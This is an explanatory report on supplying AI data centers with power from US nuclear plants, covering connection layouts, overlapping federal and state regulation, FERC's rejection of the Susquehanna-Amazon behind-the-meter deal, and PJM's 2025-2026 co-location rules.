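# AI data centers at nuclear power plants: security and regulation

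## How a data center draws power from a nuclear plant, and who regulates it

Data centers are buildings full of computer servers. Companies that train and run artificial-intelligence (AI) models need very large ones, and the biggest can draw 1,000 megawatts (MW) or more, about as much as one standard nuclear reactor produces. Since 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed contracts for nuclear power in the United States. Under most of these contracts, the nuclear plant still feeds the public grid, and the data center, sometimes in another state, takes its electricity from the same grid.

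Besides contracting for a plant's power, some developers want to place the data center next to the plant and connect it on the plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid. The industry calls this co-location. It puts a very large electricity customer beside a reactor and involves rules on grid charges, reactor safety, armed guards and computer security that separate authorities wrote for other situations.

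### Why nuclear power, and why next door

A data center runs day and night, so its owner wants a constant supply of power. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that works largely for utilities, examined the case for nuclear power in an April 2025 guide for data-center companies, *Advanced Nuclear Technology*. According to the guide, US nuclear plants produced about 93% of their theoretical maximum output over the decade to 2023, compared with 55% for combined-cycle gas plants, 34% for wind and 23% for solar. The gas figure is a poor measure of reliability, since operators often turn gas plants down when cheaper power is available. But the gap with wind and solar is real, and it matters to companies that have promised to cut their carbon emissions, because a nuclear plant emits no carbon while it runs. A nuclear plant also usually has 18 to 24 months of fuel on site,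 so bad weather seldom interrupts its fuel supply. It does have to stop for refueling, and sometimes for repairs, so a data center next to a reactor still needs electricity from somewhere else for days or weeks at a time.

Speed matters to data-center developers at least as much as low carbon emissions. In October 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, held a workshop on nuclear power for data centers, with more than 100 invited participants from data-center companies, utilities, reactor vendors and public bodies. Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers*, reported that supply from the grid alone was "losing favor" among them. Participants complained of slow connections, too few transmission lines and uncertainty about who would pay for upgrades. Developers can finish a data center before the utility has its permits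 and large transformers. Some participants sell reactors, so the sample was not neutral. Even so, participants doubted that new reactors would be on the market soon enough to help, which makes existing ones more attractive.

EPRI also cites an average wait of nearly five years to connect a new power plant to the grid. Fewer than a fifth of those requests end in a working plant. The five-year average doesn't cover data centers, which are customers and go through a different process. Delays in connecting plants can still affect them, because where a utility is short of generation, a large new customer may have to wait until someone builds more.

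An operating nuclear plant already has transmission lines and a connection contract, so a data center next door needs only a short line and a substation. EPRI thinks this could be the fastest way for a developer to get power. However, it doesn't add any electricity. If an existing plant sends 500 MW to a data center, other customers on the grid have 500 MW less, and much of the regulatory dispute over co-location stems from that reduction.

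### From the generator to the grid and back

In a nuclear plant, heat from the reactor makes steam, which turns a turbine that drives a generator. A large generator produces electricity at roughly 20,000 to 25,000 volts. That is too low for long-distance transmission, because delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes a larger current, which loses more energy as heat in the wires. So the electricity first goes through a step-up transformer, which raises the voltage to several hundred thousand volts. A short line then carries it to the switchyard, a fenced area of conductors and circuit breakers where the plant connects to the transmission lines. If one line develops a fault, the breakers can disconnect it in a fraction of a second and leave the others working. Meters near this connection record how much electricity the plant delivers to the grid. The exact position of the meters and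 the ownership of the switchyard vary from plant to plant.

The plant also uses electricity for pumps, valves, instruments and cooling. While the generator is running, a smaller transformer usually supplies most of this electricity from the generator's own output. When the generator stops, electricity comes in from the transmission lines to the switchyard, and another transformer lowers its voltage for the plant's equipment. Engineers call this supply offsite power. At some plants, the safety equipment runs on it all the time.

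Offsite power matters because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The chain reaction stops within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying, at first producing about 6% of the reactor's full-power heat. Most of today's plants need powered pumps to remove that heat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US commercial reactors and oversees their safety and security. Its design criteria require two physically independent circuits from the transmission network to the plant. Emergency generators, usually diesels, supply power if both circuits fail. Losing offsite power therefore removes one layer of protection but is not in itself an accident. EPRI lists it among the contributors to a plant's overall risk.

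A trip is an automatic, rapid shutdown of a reactor or turbine. When sensors detect a reading outside set limits, the protection system inserts the control rods or closes the steam valves without waiting for an operator. The cause can be outside the plant. If much of the demand for a generator's electricity suddenly disappears (load rejection), the turbine speeds up because it has less to push against while the reactor is still making steam at the old rate. Plants differ in how much load they can lose without tripping. EPRI cites Westinghouse training material in which the loss of more than half the load trips the plant, but under EPRI's own requirements, newer water-cooled designs must survive the loss of all of it without a reactor trip. Designers plan for trips and assume a limited number of load rejections over a plant's lifetime. A trip still removes up to about 1,000 MW from the grid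 at once, and it leaves the plant relying on offsite power just when the grid has lost a large generator.

### Four ways to connect

EPRI describes four arrangements, and they differ mainly in where the data center attaches to this chain of equipment.

With ordinary grid supply, the data center connects to the public network, beyond the nuclear plant's switchyard and meter. Electricity on a shared network can't be traced to one power station, so the data center receives whatever mix the region produces. A company that wants nuclear power can choose a region with plenty of it; seven states hold about half of US nuclear capacity. This option is technically the simplest and doesn't change the reactor's surroundings. But the company may have to wait for new power lines, and without a further contract it may not be able to claim the electricity as carbon-free.

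That further contract is a power purchase agreement, which leaves the wires and the path of offsite power the same as in ordinary grid supply. In a physical agreement, the buyer takes delivery of electricity from a named plant, generally through the grid. In a virtual agreement, only money and certificates change hands. If the two sides fix a price of $80 per megawatt-hour, the buyer pays the plant's owner $20 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $60, and the owner pays the buyer $15 when it is $95. The owner gets a steady income, and the buyer gets certificates for the carbon-free generation while buying its electricity from a local supplier. EPRI cautions that an agreement that brings no new carbon-free generation may do little to reduce emissions from the system as a whole, which company announcements tend not to mention.

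In a behind-the-meter connection, a line branches off before the point where the grid operator measures the plant's deliveries and runs to the data center's own substation. EPRI puts the practical distance at about five miles or less. The plant stays connected to the grid, so power the data center does not use can flow out through the switchyard, and offsite power can still come in. Amazon's campus beside the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania began with this arrangement. The buyer gets a long-term price, which may be lower if it can avoid the usual transmission charges. Whether it should avoid them is disputed, because a data center that draws grid power whenever its reactor stops still relies on the grid.

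The engineering is also harder. When a data center on the public network switches off, thousands of other customers and generators absorb the disturbance. Behind the meter, there may be less to absorb it, and EPRI warns that a large enough loss of load could trip the plant more easily. The plant's engineers have to add protective equipment and check that faults and switching operations on the new line do not disrupt the generator or the circuits that supply offsite power.

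In a direct connection, the plant supplies only the data center and has no line to the grid. EPRI considers this unlikely except in special cases, such as a remote site with a suitable reactor. Without offsite power, the plant must start, run and shut down on its own resources. Some designs can do this without endangering the public, but the plant itself may still be at risk. Reactors cooled by molten salt or liquid sodium need heating to keep the coolant from solidifying, and a frozen coolant circuit could wreck the plant. The reactor would also have to adjust its output whenever the data center's demand changed, and the data center would have to run on its backup generators during every refueling. EPRI suggests linking several reactors electrically or keeping a grid line in reserve, though a reserve line would make the arrangement close to a behind-the-meter connection.

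The terms for these layouts are not standard. *Preliminary Analysis of Nuclear-Powered Data Center Scenarios* (Stauff, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study from three US national laboratories, uses "direct connection" for layouts that keep the link to the grid and calls a plant and data center with no such link an islanded microgrid. It distinguishes five layouts, including a microgrid with a backup grid connection. Its calculations favor large reactors where grid support is available and a larger number of small reactors where it is not. That makes sense, because a site without grid support has to keep running when one of its reactors is down.

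### Contracts that run over the grid

Many data centers that companies describe as nuclear-powered are not at a nuclear plant. Three contracts show what the phrase can mean.

In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. (The 1979 accident happened in unit 2.) The owner, Constellation, closed unit 1 in 2019 and later renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center. It is one of three closed US plants that their owners hope to revive, and Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* lists Microsoft and Google as backers. The headline is premature, because no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began to decommission it, according to the Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Palisades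 in Michigan, the plant closest to restarting, paused its fuel loading after a fuel assembly tilted out of position.

Crane has passed some of its regulatory steps. The NRC completed its environmental review in September 2026 and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). By then Constellation had asked the NRC for an exemption and three license amendments, which it needs before it can operate the reactor. It expected to return 835 MW to the grid in 2027. Because the plant will sell into the public system, it needs capacity interconnection rights, which set how much of its output may count as dependable supply at its grid connection. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, let Constellation transfer 760 MW of these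 rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

Meta's contract concerns a plant that is already running. Constellation (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would sell Meta the output of its Clinton plant in Illinois, 1,121 MW, for 20 years from June 2027. The plant nearly closed in 2017 after years of losses, and the state subsidy that has kept it open expires in mid-2027. Its power will continue to flow to the local grid. Meta is buying the right to count that power toward its clean-energy target, which is why Foley's *Constellation and Meta PPA* calls the agreement virtual. Constellation also plans to raise the plant's output by 30 MW. The rest of the deal preserves existing generation, which helps if the plant would otherwise have closed, but it gives the region no new supply for Meta's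 data centers.

Under a September 2026 agreement with Georgia Power, Google would help pay for uprates at old reactors. An uprate is an increase in the power at which a plant may run, and it usually involves new turbines, pumps or cooling equipment. The uprates would add about 96 MW at two reactors at the Vogtle plant and two at Hatch, according to World Nuclear News' *Google agreement to support Georgia plant uprates* (2026). Google would pay through a new tariff and receive credits for the carbon-free electricity, while the power would go to the grid. Swartz (2026), in *Georgia Power nuclear reactors to get huge face-lift, paid partly by Google*, reported the utility's estimate that Google's payments would bring other customers $900 million in benefits over the life of the units. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because the public version of the subscription agreement is entirely redacted.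 When Georgia Power filed the papers on September 21, the state's Public Service Commission had already approved the Vogtle uprates but had not yet ruled on the Hatch uprates or the agreement with Google.

These contracts may change who pays for a reactor or whether it runs at all. An uprate also changes the reactor itself, so the NRC has to approve it. None of the contracts puts a data center on the plant's side of the meter, so a failure at a Microsoft or Meta data center can affect the reactor only through the public grid, as a failure at a steelworks could.

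### Who regulates what

Federal and state regulators each control different parts of a co-located project. Federal law gives FERC authority over the wholesale market and interstate transmission, and leaves retail sales to the states. A plant owner's sale of electricity to a data center that will use it on site is a retail sale, so state law decides whether the owner may make it. Some states require all generation to pass through the grid and the local utility. The plant's own connection to the transmission network normally falls under FERC. A behind-the-meter project can therefore comply with state law and still fail to win FERC's approval, as the Susquehanna project did in 2024.

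| Body | What it controls | Its part in a co-located project |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales | The plant's interconnection service agreement, the contract that sets the terms of its grid connection; charges for using the transmission network |
| NRC | Licensing, safety and security of commercial reactors | Effects of the data center on the plant, but not the data center itself |
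| North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, under FERC's oversight | Planning, protection and coordination where the plant meets the grid |
| Grid operators, such as PJM in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. | Daily running of the grid and, in many regions, the power market | Studies of whether the grid stays stable and well supplied |
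| States | Retail sales, local distribution and most decisions on where to build | Permission for a direct sale; approval of utility tariffs such as Georgia Power's |

Regulatory responsibilities overlap and vary by region. Grid operators such as PJM write their own detailed rules, which take effect only if FERC accepts them. FERC has little authority over rates on the grid in most of Texas, where the state does more of the regulating. The NRC requires nuclear plants to have offsite power for safety, but it does not regulate the lines that deliver it. A NERC standard covers this connection by requiring the operators of a nuclear plant and of the surrounding grid to agree in writing on what the plant needs and how they will provide it. A data center connected between the plant and the grid is a third party to that arrangement.

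### Zones around the reactor

NRC rules define four zones on a nuclear plant's land, which partly determine where a data center may be built. The exclusion area is a safety zone that limits the radiation people nearby could receive in an accident. The other three are security zones, one inside another. The safety and security boundaries need not coincide, so a building can be well outside the guarded part of a plant and still be in its exclusion area.

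- Exclusion area: the land around a reactor where the plant's operator must have authority over all activities, including the power to remove people and property.
- Owner-controlled area: the outer property, where the plant's owner can restrict access.
- Protected area: the zone within that property that has physical barriers around it and controls on everyone who enters.
- Vital area: a space inside the protected area that holds equipment whose failure or destruction could expose the public to radiation.

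## Susquehanna and Amazon: the first large deal and FERC's refusal

The Susquehanna nuclear plant in northeastern Pennsylvania has two units of 1,260 MW each. Talen Energy, an independent power producer, owns most of the plant through a subsidiary. PPL Electric Utilities owns the transmission lines in the area, and PJM operates them as part of the regional grid. All three are parties to the plant's interconnection service agreement. If its terms differ from PJM's standard form, PJM has to file them with FERC and justify them. FERC decided the case on that requirement, although the parties argued mostly about money and reliability.

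### From a study to 300 MW

In April 2021 PJM filed an agreement to study, at Talen's expense, how the transmission system would perform if the plant supplied large data centers behind the meter. According to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), PJM filed an amended interconnection service agreement in February 2023 that let Talen connect up to 150 MW of data-center load behind each unit, or 300 MW in all. Talen had to give up a matching amount of its capacity interconnection rights. It also had to install equipment that would keep power from flowing from PPL's lines to the data center and disconnect the data center if the plant stopped generating.

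Nobody objected, and FERC's staff accepted the agreement by letter in March 2023, as they can with uncontested filings. They accepted a further amendment the same way in May 2024. The commissioners had not yet considered whether the arrangement was fair to other customers, or what the data center should pay if it used the grid after all.

Talen was also developing Cumulus, a data-center campus beside the plant. In March 2024 it sold the campus to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, for $650 million. Amazon planned 960 MW of data centers there and had a long-term agreement for power from the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*. The planned 960 MW was more than three times what the interconnection service agreement allowed.

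### What the plant gave up

PJM runs a capacity market, which pays power plants for committing in advance to be available. A plant's capacity interconnection rights limit how much it can offer there. Electricity that goes straight to a data center is not available to the grid, so the plant's rights have to fall as the data center grows. The amendment that FERC's staff accepted in May 2024 reduced them at both units, and PJM carried the figures into its next filing:

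- Unit 1: 1,260 − 13 − 148 = 1,099 MW
- Unit 2: 1,260 − 13 = 1,247 MW

The 13 MW is a deduction for each unit's performance and is unrelated to Amazon. The 148 MW is the data center's share, all of it from unit 1. Together the two units could still count as 2,346 MW of dependable supply. If Talen kept giving up one megawatt of rights for each megawatt of data-center load, that figure would fall to 2,014 MW at 480 MW of load and 1,534 MW at 960 MW.

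This accounting stops Talen from selling the same capacity twice, but it doesn't replace the supply that other customers lose. Under PJM's proposed terms, Talen would not automatically recover the rights it had given up if the data center used less power than planned.

### The request for 480 MW

On June 3, 2024, PJM asked FERC to accept another amendment, which would raise the limit from 300 to 480 MW. In the filing, PJM also disclosed Talen's plan to reach 960 MW.

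The 480 MW limit came from PJM's study of the surrounding grid and does not measure how much data-center load the reactors could safely serve. PJM found that Talen could divert that much power without a material effect on the transmission system. Diverting more would cause "generation deliverability violations", which means that the network could no longer reliably carry the output of the region's power plants to customers. This can happen even though the data center is next to the plant, because customers elsewhere still need the electricity they used to get from Susquehanna. Other plants have to supply it, often over different lines, some of which may have little room to spare. FERC's order does not identify the lines or the upgrades needed. The second half of Amazon's campus would have to wait until the violations were resolved.

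The amendment also contained new operating rules, mostly for outages. If the plant's output failed, a breaker would open and cut off the data center, which would have to run on its own backup generators or shut down. The plant's second unit could take over only if PJM authorized it in advance, even when the outage was unplanned. PJM would first check whether the region needed the second unit's power. Talen could not install equipment to switch units automatically. In some conditions Talen would also have to buy replacement capacity, because it had already committed the second unit's output to the grid.

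PJM wanted this control because the grid could otherwise lose power from both units when one tripped. Suppose unit 1 is sending 480 MW to Amazon and 780 MW to the grid when it trips. The grid loses 780 MW. If unit 2 automatically began supplying the data center, the grid would lose another 480 MW while it was already short of power.

These rules protect the grid more than the reactor. The data center disconnects after the plant's generation has failed, so the disconnection does not cause the trip. The rules do little about a data center that suddenly stops drawing power while the reactor is running normally.

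PPL supported the amendment because it thought the older agreement was inadequate. It warned that if a unit tripped under the old terms, the data center could start drawing power from PPL's lines through the idle plant's equipment, adding a load that PPL had not been able to see before and without giving it notice.

### The $140 million estimate

Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), which own utilities across the PJM region, protested the amendment on June 24, 2024, and asked FERC to reject it or hold a hearing. Their most widely quoted argument was that the amendment could shift up to $140 million a year in costs onto other customers.

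Most of the cost of a grid is fixed. The owners of the lines recover that cost from all users, so if one large user pays nothing, the others pay more. Two experts for Exelon and AEP estimated what a 480 MW data center running at 98% of its maximum demand would pay as an ordinary large customer of PPL. They included transmission, distribution, certain PJM services, and various surcharges and taxes. The data center would use about 4.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so the estimate comes to roughly $34 per megawatt-hour.

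Talen replied that the experts had calculated PPL's lost revenue and called it a cost to customers. PPL had built nothing to serve the data center, so it had no such costs to pass on. Talen argued that PPL had at most missed an opportunity. PPL, which would have collected the money, also thought the estimate was too high. Exelon and AEP answered that their critics had found no error in the calculation and had offered no figure of their own.

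The estimate is a useful measure of what Amazon would save by connecting behind the meter. Other customers' losses depend on what Amazon would otherwise have done. If it would have built the same data center as an ordinary PPL customer, its payments would have covered part of the existing grid's cost, and other customers would lose that contribution, minus whatever PPL would have spent on new equipment to serve it. If it would have built in another region, Pennsylvania customers would lose little or nothing in grid charges. FERC never held a hearing on the estimate, so nobody cross-examined the experts on either assumption.

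Both sides also had money at stake. Constellation, which wanted to be able to make similar deals, accused the protesters of wanting to build more transmission lines, on which utilities earn a regulated return. Exelon and AEP said they supported co-location as long as the data centers paid for the network they used.

### Dependence on the grid

Talen argued that the data center should be exempt from grid charges because it would not use the grid. Exelon and AEP replied that the plant itself takes electricity from the grid and cannot run without it, so a data center that depends on the plant also depends on the grid. They also argued that the data center's demand varies while reactors usually run at steady output, so other power plants have to adjust. They added that the grid provides spare generation in case a unit fails, helps hold the voltage steady, and has plants that can restart the system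 after a blackout, which Susquehanna cannot do. In their view, the data center differed from an ordinary customer only in the position of its meter, which affects how its electricity use is accounted for but not how the electricity physically flows.

They could also point to a failure in November 2023, when one of the Susquehanna units had an unplanned outage and the data center drew power from the grid for several hours. Talen acknowledged this in October 2024 and said the data center should have drawn on the other unit. Talen also said it had paid PPL the applicable charges and had since installed more equipment to prevent a repeat. The outage happened within a year of the agreement that required Talen to keep grid power from reaching the data center. It weakens the claim that the data center could not use the grid and supports PPL's wish for stricter terms, though one failure is not enough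 to estimate how often such equipment fails, and Talen may well have fixed the problem.

Exelon and AEP also objected that the Susquehanna agreement would make automatic load separation a permanent part of operations. Grid operators generally use such schemes only until they can build a permanent solution, and they normally cut off customers only as a last resort. Constellation replied that it is straightforward to engineer a relay that disconnects a customer when its generator trips. PJM and PPL had reviewed the details of the Susquehanna scheme, but neither Constellation's expert nor the protesters' expert had.

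Constellation argued that the generator, if anyone, was the user of the other grid services, and that FERC had previously decided not to charge generators for them. This is a fair reading of who had paid in the past, but it is less persuasive about who benefits, because the data center can run on a steady supply only while the generator stays synchronized with the rest of the grid.

In its amendment, PJM stated that the data center was "not Network Load", the term for demand that uses, and pays for, PJM's main transmission service. Exelon and AEP said that the only alternative in the tariff, PJM's book of rates and conditions, was to reserve transmission between two named points, which the data center had not done either. PJM called its wording a statement of fact, since no one had signed the data center up for network service. It said that the amendment left open whether the data center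 benefited from the grid, and that FERC could add charges later. But at a Maryland hearing in September 2024, PJM came close to the protesters' argument when it said that any co-located load synchronized with its system "benefits from the use of the transmission system and ancillary services".

### If every nuclear plant did the same

PJM's independent Market Monitor, a private firm that checks the region's power market for unfair or inefficient conduct, was more concerned about the precedent than about one data center. It said the filing depended on the "illusion" that a data center at a nuclear plant could be fully isolated from the grid. It warned that the effects would be extreme if all the nuclear plants in PJM made similar deals. Power would flow differently over a network that utilities had built largely to deliver nuclear electricity. Energy prices would rise as more expensive plants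 replaced the nuclear output, and capacity prices would rise as supply fell. Emissions would probably rise because many of the replacement plants burn fossil fuels.

Talen's economists argued persuasively that if a data center will be built anyway, it adds the same demand to the region whether it connects at the plant or to the public network. Other generators have to make up the difference either way. The Monitor's warning about energy prices is therefore partly about data centers in general.

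The reply holds only if the data center would be built at the same time with or without co-location. Developers like co-location because it is quick, so it could add demand to the system before anyone has built new supply. The reply also doesn't settle the question of grid charges or answer the Monitor's point that the network was designed for nuclear power to flow out from these plants. PJM's study supports the Monitor's point, since it found problems with co-located load above 480 MW at a single plant.

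The Monitor did accept one of Talen's points, that the amendment covered reliability problems the existing agreement did not. But it thought the need for such detailed rules was evidence that the data center would remain tied to the grid.

### The refusal

FERC rejected the amendment on November 1, 2024. Mark Christie and Lindsay See formed the majority, Chairman Willie Phillips dissented, and the other two commissioners did not take part.

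The majority based its decision on Order No. 2003, which requires grid operators to use a standard agreement when they connect generators larger than 20 MW. FERC adopted the rule in 2003 to speed up connections and to stop operators from favoring their own power plants. An operator that wants different terms for one plant has a "high burden" to show that the changes are necessary, even if they are as good as the standard terms or better. FERC recognizes that "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues, or other unique factors" can make special terms necessary, but only in a small number of extraordinary cases. The majority did not rule on the $140 million estimate, on whether the data center used the grid, or on whether co-location was a good idea.

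In August 2024 FERC's staff asked PJM to explain how its proposed terms met this test. PJM answered that Susquehanna was the first connection of its kind between an existing nuclear plant and a large data center, and that it had written the terms for this site. But PJM had published guidance on co-located load for its whole region in April 2024, after its members had talked for almost two years without agreeing on rules. The majority found that six clauses of the Susquehanna amendment mirrored that guidance, including those on the back-up unit, outages and "not Network Load". If the same terms suited other plants, they did not meet a need unique to Susquehanna.

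Some of PJM's explanations weakened its case for a special exception because they were better arguments for a general rule. PJM said one clause was necessary because other companies, though not Talen, believed they could add data centers without telling PJM. It defended another clause by saying that other market participants had claimed to be confused.

There is a practical case for the majority's approach, because everyone affected can comment on a proposed general rule, while an agreement for one plant can set a precedent without that scrutiny. But PJM had no general rules to apply, and its members had failed to write any. The refusal also left the earlier agreement in force, so Amazon could still use up to 300 MW at Susquehanna without the stricter operating terms that PPL wanted. PPL had warned that this would put it and PJM in an untenable position.

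Christie wrote separately that the refusal was "without prejudice", so PJM could try again with a better case. He said the arrangement might make sense and might be lawful, but PJM had not proved it. He also thought approval would set a precedent for similar deals, with "huge ramifications for both grid reliability and consumer costs". FERC had held a technical conference on co-location the same day, and Christie wanted the commission to "get it right" before it approved anything.

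### The national-security dissent

Phillips called the decision "a step backward for both electric reliability and national security". He would have accepted the amendment, required PJM to report regularly on how the arrangement worked, and let PJM's members keep negotiating general rules. He thought FERC allowed exceptions for cases like this first-of-its-kind connection.

He had specific evidence on reliability. PJM had studied the additional 180 MW and found that it required no transmission upgrades. The amendment would have made Talen share data about shutdowns and report equipment malfunctions, and it had more detailed terms for separating the data center. PPL, which would have to deal with any failure on its lines, said these terms would improve reliability, and the majority gave no technical reason to disagree.

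Phillips's national-security argument was more general. He reasoned that the United States needs to stay ahead in AI, which requires a massive investment in data centers and reliable electricity to run them, so an obstacle to supplying that electricity puts American leadership at risk. He cited a White House memorandum on AI and national security from the previous week. The majority replied that he had given no details of how its order would harm either reliability or national security. Christie called both claims unproven on the record.

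The majority had the stronger argument on national security. Even if AI leadership depends on electricity, it need not depend on 180 MW at one site or on a connection behind the meter. Phillips would have needed to show that Amazon could not get the power another way without a damaging delay. He also conceded that data centers should pay their fair share of grid costs, so his position was closer to the protesters' than the tone of his dissent suggests. He wanted to settle the charges after approval, while Christie wanted to settle them first.

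### Rehearing and appeal

PJM did not pursue the amendment further. Talen's subsidiary asked FERC to reconsider, as it had to before it could go to court. On April 10, 2025, FERC upheld its refusal. Christie and See again supported the refusal and Phillips opposed it, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Sustains Order Rejecting Expanded Susquehanna Co-located Load Arrangement* (2025).

In March 2025, PJM apparently withdrew the general guidance that had led FERC to reject the amendment. FERC's *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) argues that a court must nevertheless judge the refusal on the record as it stood in November 2024, and that Talen should have filed a motion to reopen that record if it wanted the change considered.

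Phillips repeated his dissent but hoped that a wider proceeding would solve the problem (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility*, 2025). FERC had opened that proceeding in February 2025. In December, it found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable (*Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing*, 2025).

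Talen's subsidiary challenged the refusal in the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. In August 2025 it told the court that FERC had misapplied its own test, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FERC Arbitrarily Rejected Amazon Nuclear Energy Deal, Court Told* (2025). The test allows special terms for "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues, or other unique factors", and the two sides disagreed partly over the word "other". Talen's side read the list as three separate justifications, of which only the last had to be unique. On that reading, FERC was wrong to reject the amendment just because its terms might suit other plants. FERC answered in October that "other unique factors" implies that everything on the list must be unique, and that it had applied the test this way for two decades. It also said that a novel business arrangement does not by itself raise a novel legal issue.

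FERC's reading fits the grammar and serves the purpose of a standard agreement, but it makes the exception very narrow. The first connection of a new kind will often raise issues that later ones share, so an operator may have trouble showing that those issues are unique, even when the standard terms don't address them.

FERC mainly asked the court to dismiss the case without deciding the merits, because Talen had by then agreed to give up the behind-the-meter connection. FERC argued that the company had solved its own problem and was asking for advice about some future project. There is no known ruling from the court.

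### The new contract

On June 11, 2025, seven months after the refusal, Talen Energy (2025) announced a new agreement to sell Amazon up to 1,920 MW from Susquehanna. That is four times the 480 MW that FERC had rejected, and about three quarters of the plant's capacity. The contract runs for 17 years and is worth $18 billion, according to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. The power can go to Amazon data centers across Pennsylvania. Converge Digest's *Amazon Expands Nuclear Power with Talen Energy* reported that deliveries are to reach the full amount by 2032, or sooner if possible, and continue until at least 2042. The two companies also plan to explore building small reactors and increasing the existing plant's output.

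The electricity now has to pass through the grid. Talen acts as Amazon's retail supplier, and PPL provides transmission and delivery. The industry calls this supply "front of the meter", meaning that PJM's meters record the plant's output before it reaches the customer. Talen said the arrangement did not need FERC's approval, according to Utility Dive. The arrangement avoids the dispute over special terms because Amazon's data centers become ordinary grid customers.

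Under this arrangement, Amazon pays for delivery, but its data center can draw on the rest of the grid when a reactor stops instead of having to disconnect. Talen also doesn't need PJM's permission to divert a second unit to the data center. Amazon's payments help other customers cover the cost of the network, but the region still has to replace up to 1,920 MW of supply, as it would have with a connection behind the meter.

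The contract is also relevant to Phillips's warning. Within months of the refusal, Amazon agreed to buy far more nuclear power from Susquehanna than before. The refusal may still have caused a delay, since the full supply could take until 2032 and depends on transmission upgrades that the original 480 MW did not need.

Talen kept the existing 300 MW arrangement behind the meter while it waited for a new grid connection. It expected to move the campus to grid supply in spring 2026, after changes to the transmission system, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. On that schedule, the campus should now be receiving electricity through PPL's network. The Amazon contract was still in place in November 2026, when Talen counted it toward future earnings in *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026). The campus remains beside the reactors,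 so the new connection does not remove the nuclear safety questions that led Talen to make a submission to the NRC in 2022.

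## PJM's rules for co-located data centers, 2025 and 2026

FERC rejected the Susquehanna amendment in November 2024, which left plant owners without general rules for similar projects. Three weeks later Constellation filed a complaint, arguing that PJM's tariff was unlawful because it had no rules for how a generator could serve a data center behind the meter. Constellation asked FERC to write PJM's informal guidance on co-location into the tariff. In February 2025 FERC merged the complaint with a broader case of its own. By June 2026 FERC had settled most of the terms on which a data center beside a power plant in PJM may use the grid.

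### From one contract to a general rule

On February 20, 2025, FERC ordered PJM and the utilities that own the region's transmission lines to "show cause", which meant defending the tariff or explaining how to fix it. FERC acted under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it change rates and terms already in force. It must first find them "unjust and unreasonable", or unduly discriminatory, and then set a replacement. FERC could therefore impose a change that PJM did not want, whereas in the Susquehanna case PJM had proposed the change and had to justify it.

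PJM told FERC that the tariff was lawful, then listed eight ways to serve a co-located data center and supported five of them. One of the options it opposed would put a data center behind the plant's meter, with equipment to disconnect the data center if the plant stopped, and let it draw backup power from the grid when PJM allowed it. This was close to the arrangement PJM had asked FERC to approve for Susquehanna nine months earlier. PJM now objected that the arrangement depended on protective equipment, because it had seen such equipment fail and thought the risk would grow with the number of sites.

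On December 18, 2025, FERC found, without dissent, that PJM's tariff was unjust and unreasonable. Utilities had treated similar projects differently because the tariff did not specify what a plant owner had to do. The tariff also had no service for data centers willing to limit how much power they took from the grid, and it let co-located data centers benefit from some grid services without paying for them. Commissioner David Rosner wrote separately that large customers should be allowed to connect to power plants in ways that lower grid costs.

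Under the new rules, a plant owner that serves or wants to serve a co-located data center must name an "Eligible Customer", a company entitled to buy transmission service. That company buys the service for the data center. It can be an intermediary or, where state law permits, the data center itself. The only alternative FERC gave owners is to disconnect the plant from the grid and supply the data center in isolation. This is hardly practical for today's nuclear plants, because they would lose their offsite power.

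PJM then tried to define co-location by the point where ownership of the equipment changes, instead of the point where the plant joins the grid. FERC rejected that definition in April in its *Order on Compliance and Directing Further Compliance* (2026). The definition might have let utilities delay a project by refusing to agree on where ownership changed, according to Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) in *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*, an analysis from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher. On June 18, FERC upheld most of its December decision, changed part of it and set many of the missing terms in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026).

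### What a data center can buy

Under PJM's standard service, called network service, a customer can draw power at any time, and PJM plans transmission lines and buys generating capacity to meet that customer's demand. A co-located data center can choose this service, but it has to pay for its full demand, even if the reactor next door normally supplies all of it. FERC also ordered PJM to offer three new services.

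- Interim non-firm service is for a data center that has asked for network service but is waiting for grid upgrades. It pays the network rate but no capacity charge, because PJM buys no capacity for it. PJM offers only as much as the existing grid can reliably deliver, and can interrupt the supply in an emergency. The service ends when the upgrades are complete.
- Firm contract demand service gives the data center a fixed number of megawatts with the same priority as other firm customers. It pays for transmission and capacity on that amount and may not draw more. The minimum term is one year, with limits on switching to non-firm service when capacity prices rise.
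- Non-firm contract demand service lets the data center reserve grid power for periods from an hour to a month, if the lines have room. PJM can cut it off in an emergency and buys no capacity for it. A data center that never intends to use grid power takes this service at 0 MW.

A data center can combine the two contract demand services, but it cannot combine either one with network or interim service. PJM wanted to sell non-firm service only while the co-located plant was offline. Wilson and colleagues reported that FERC rejected this limit, so data centers must be able to buy non-firm service on any day when firm customers do not need the lines.

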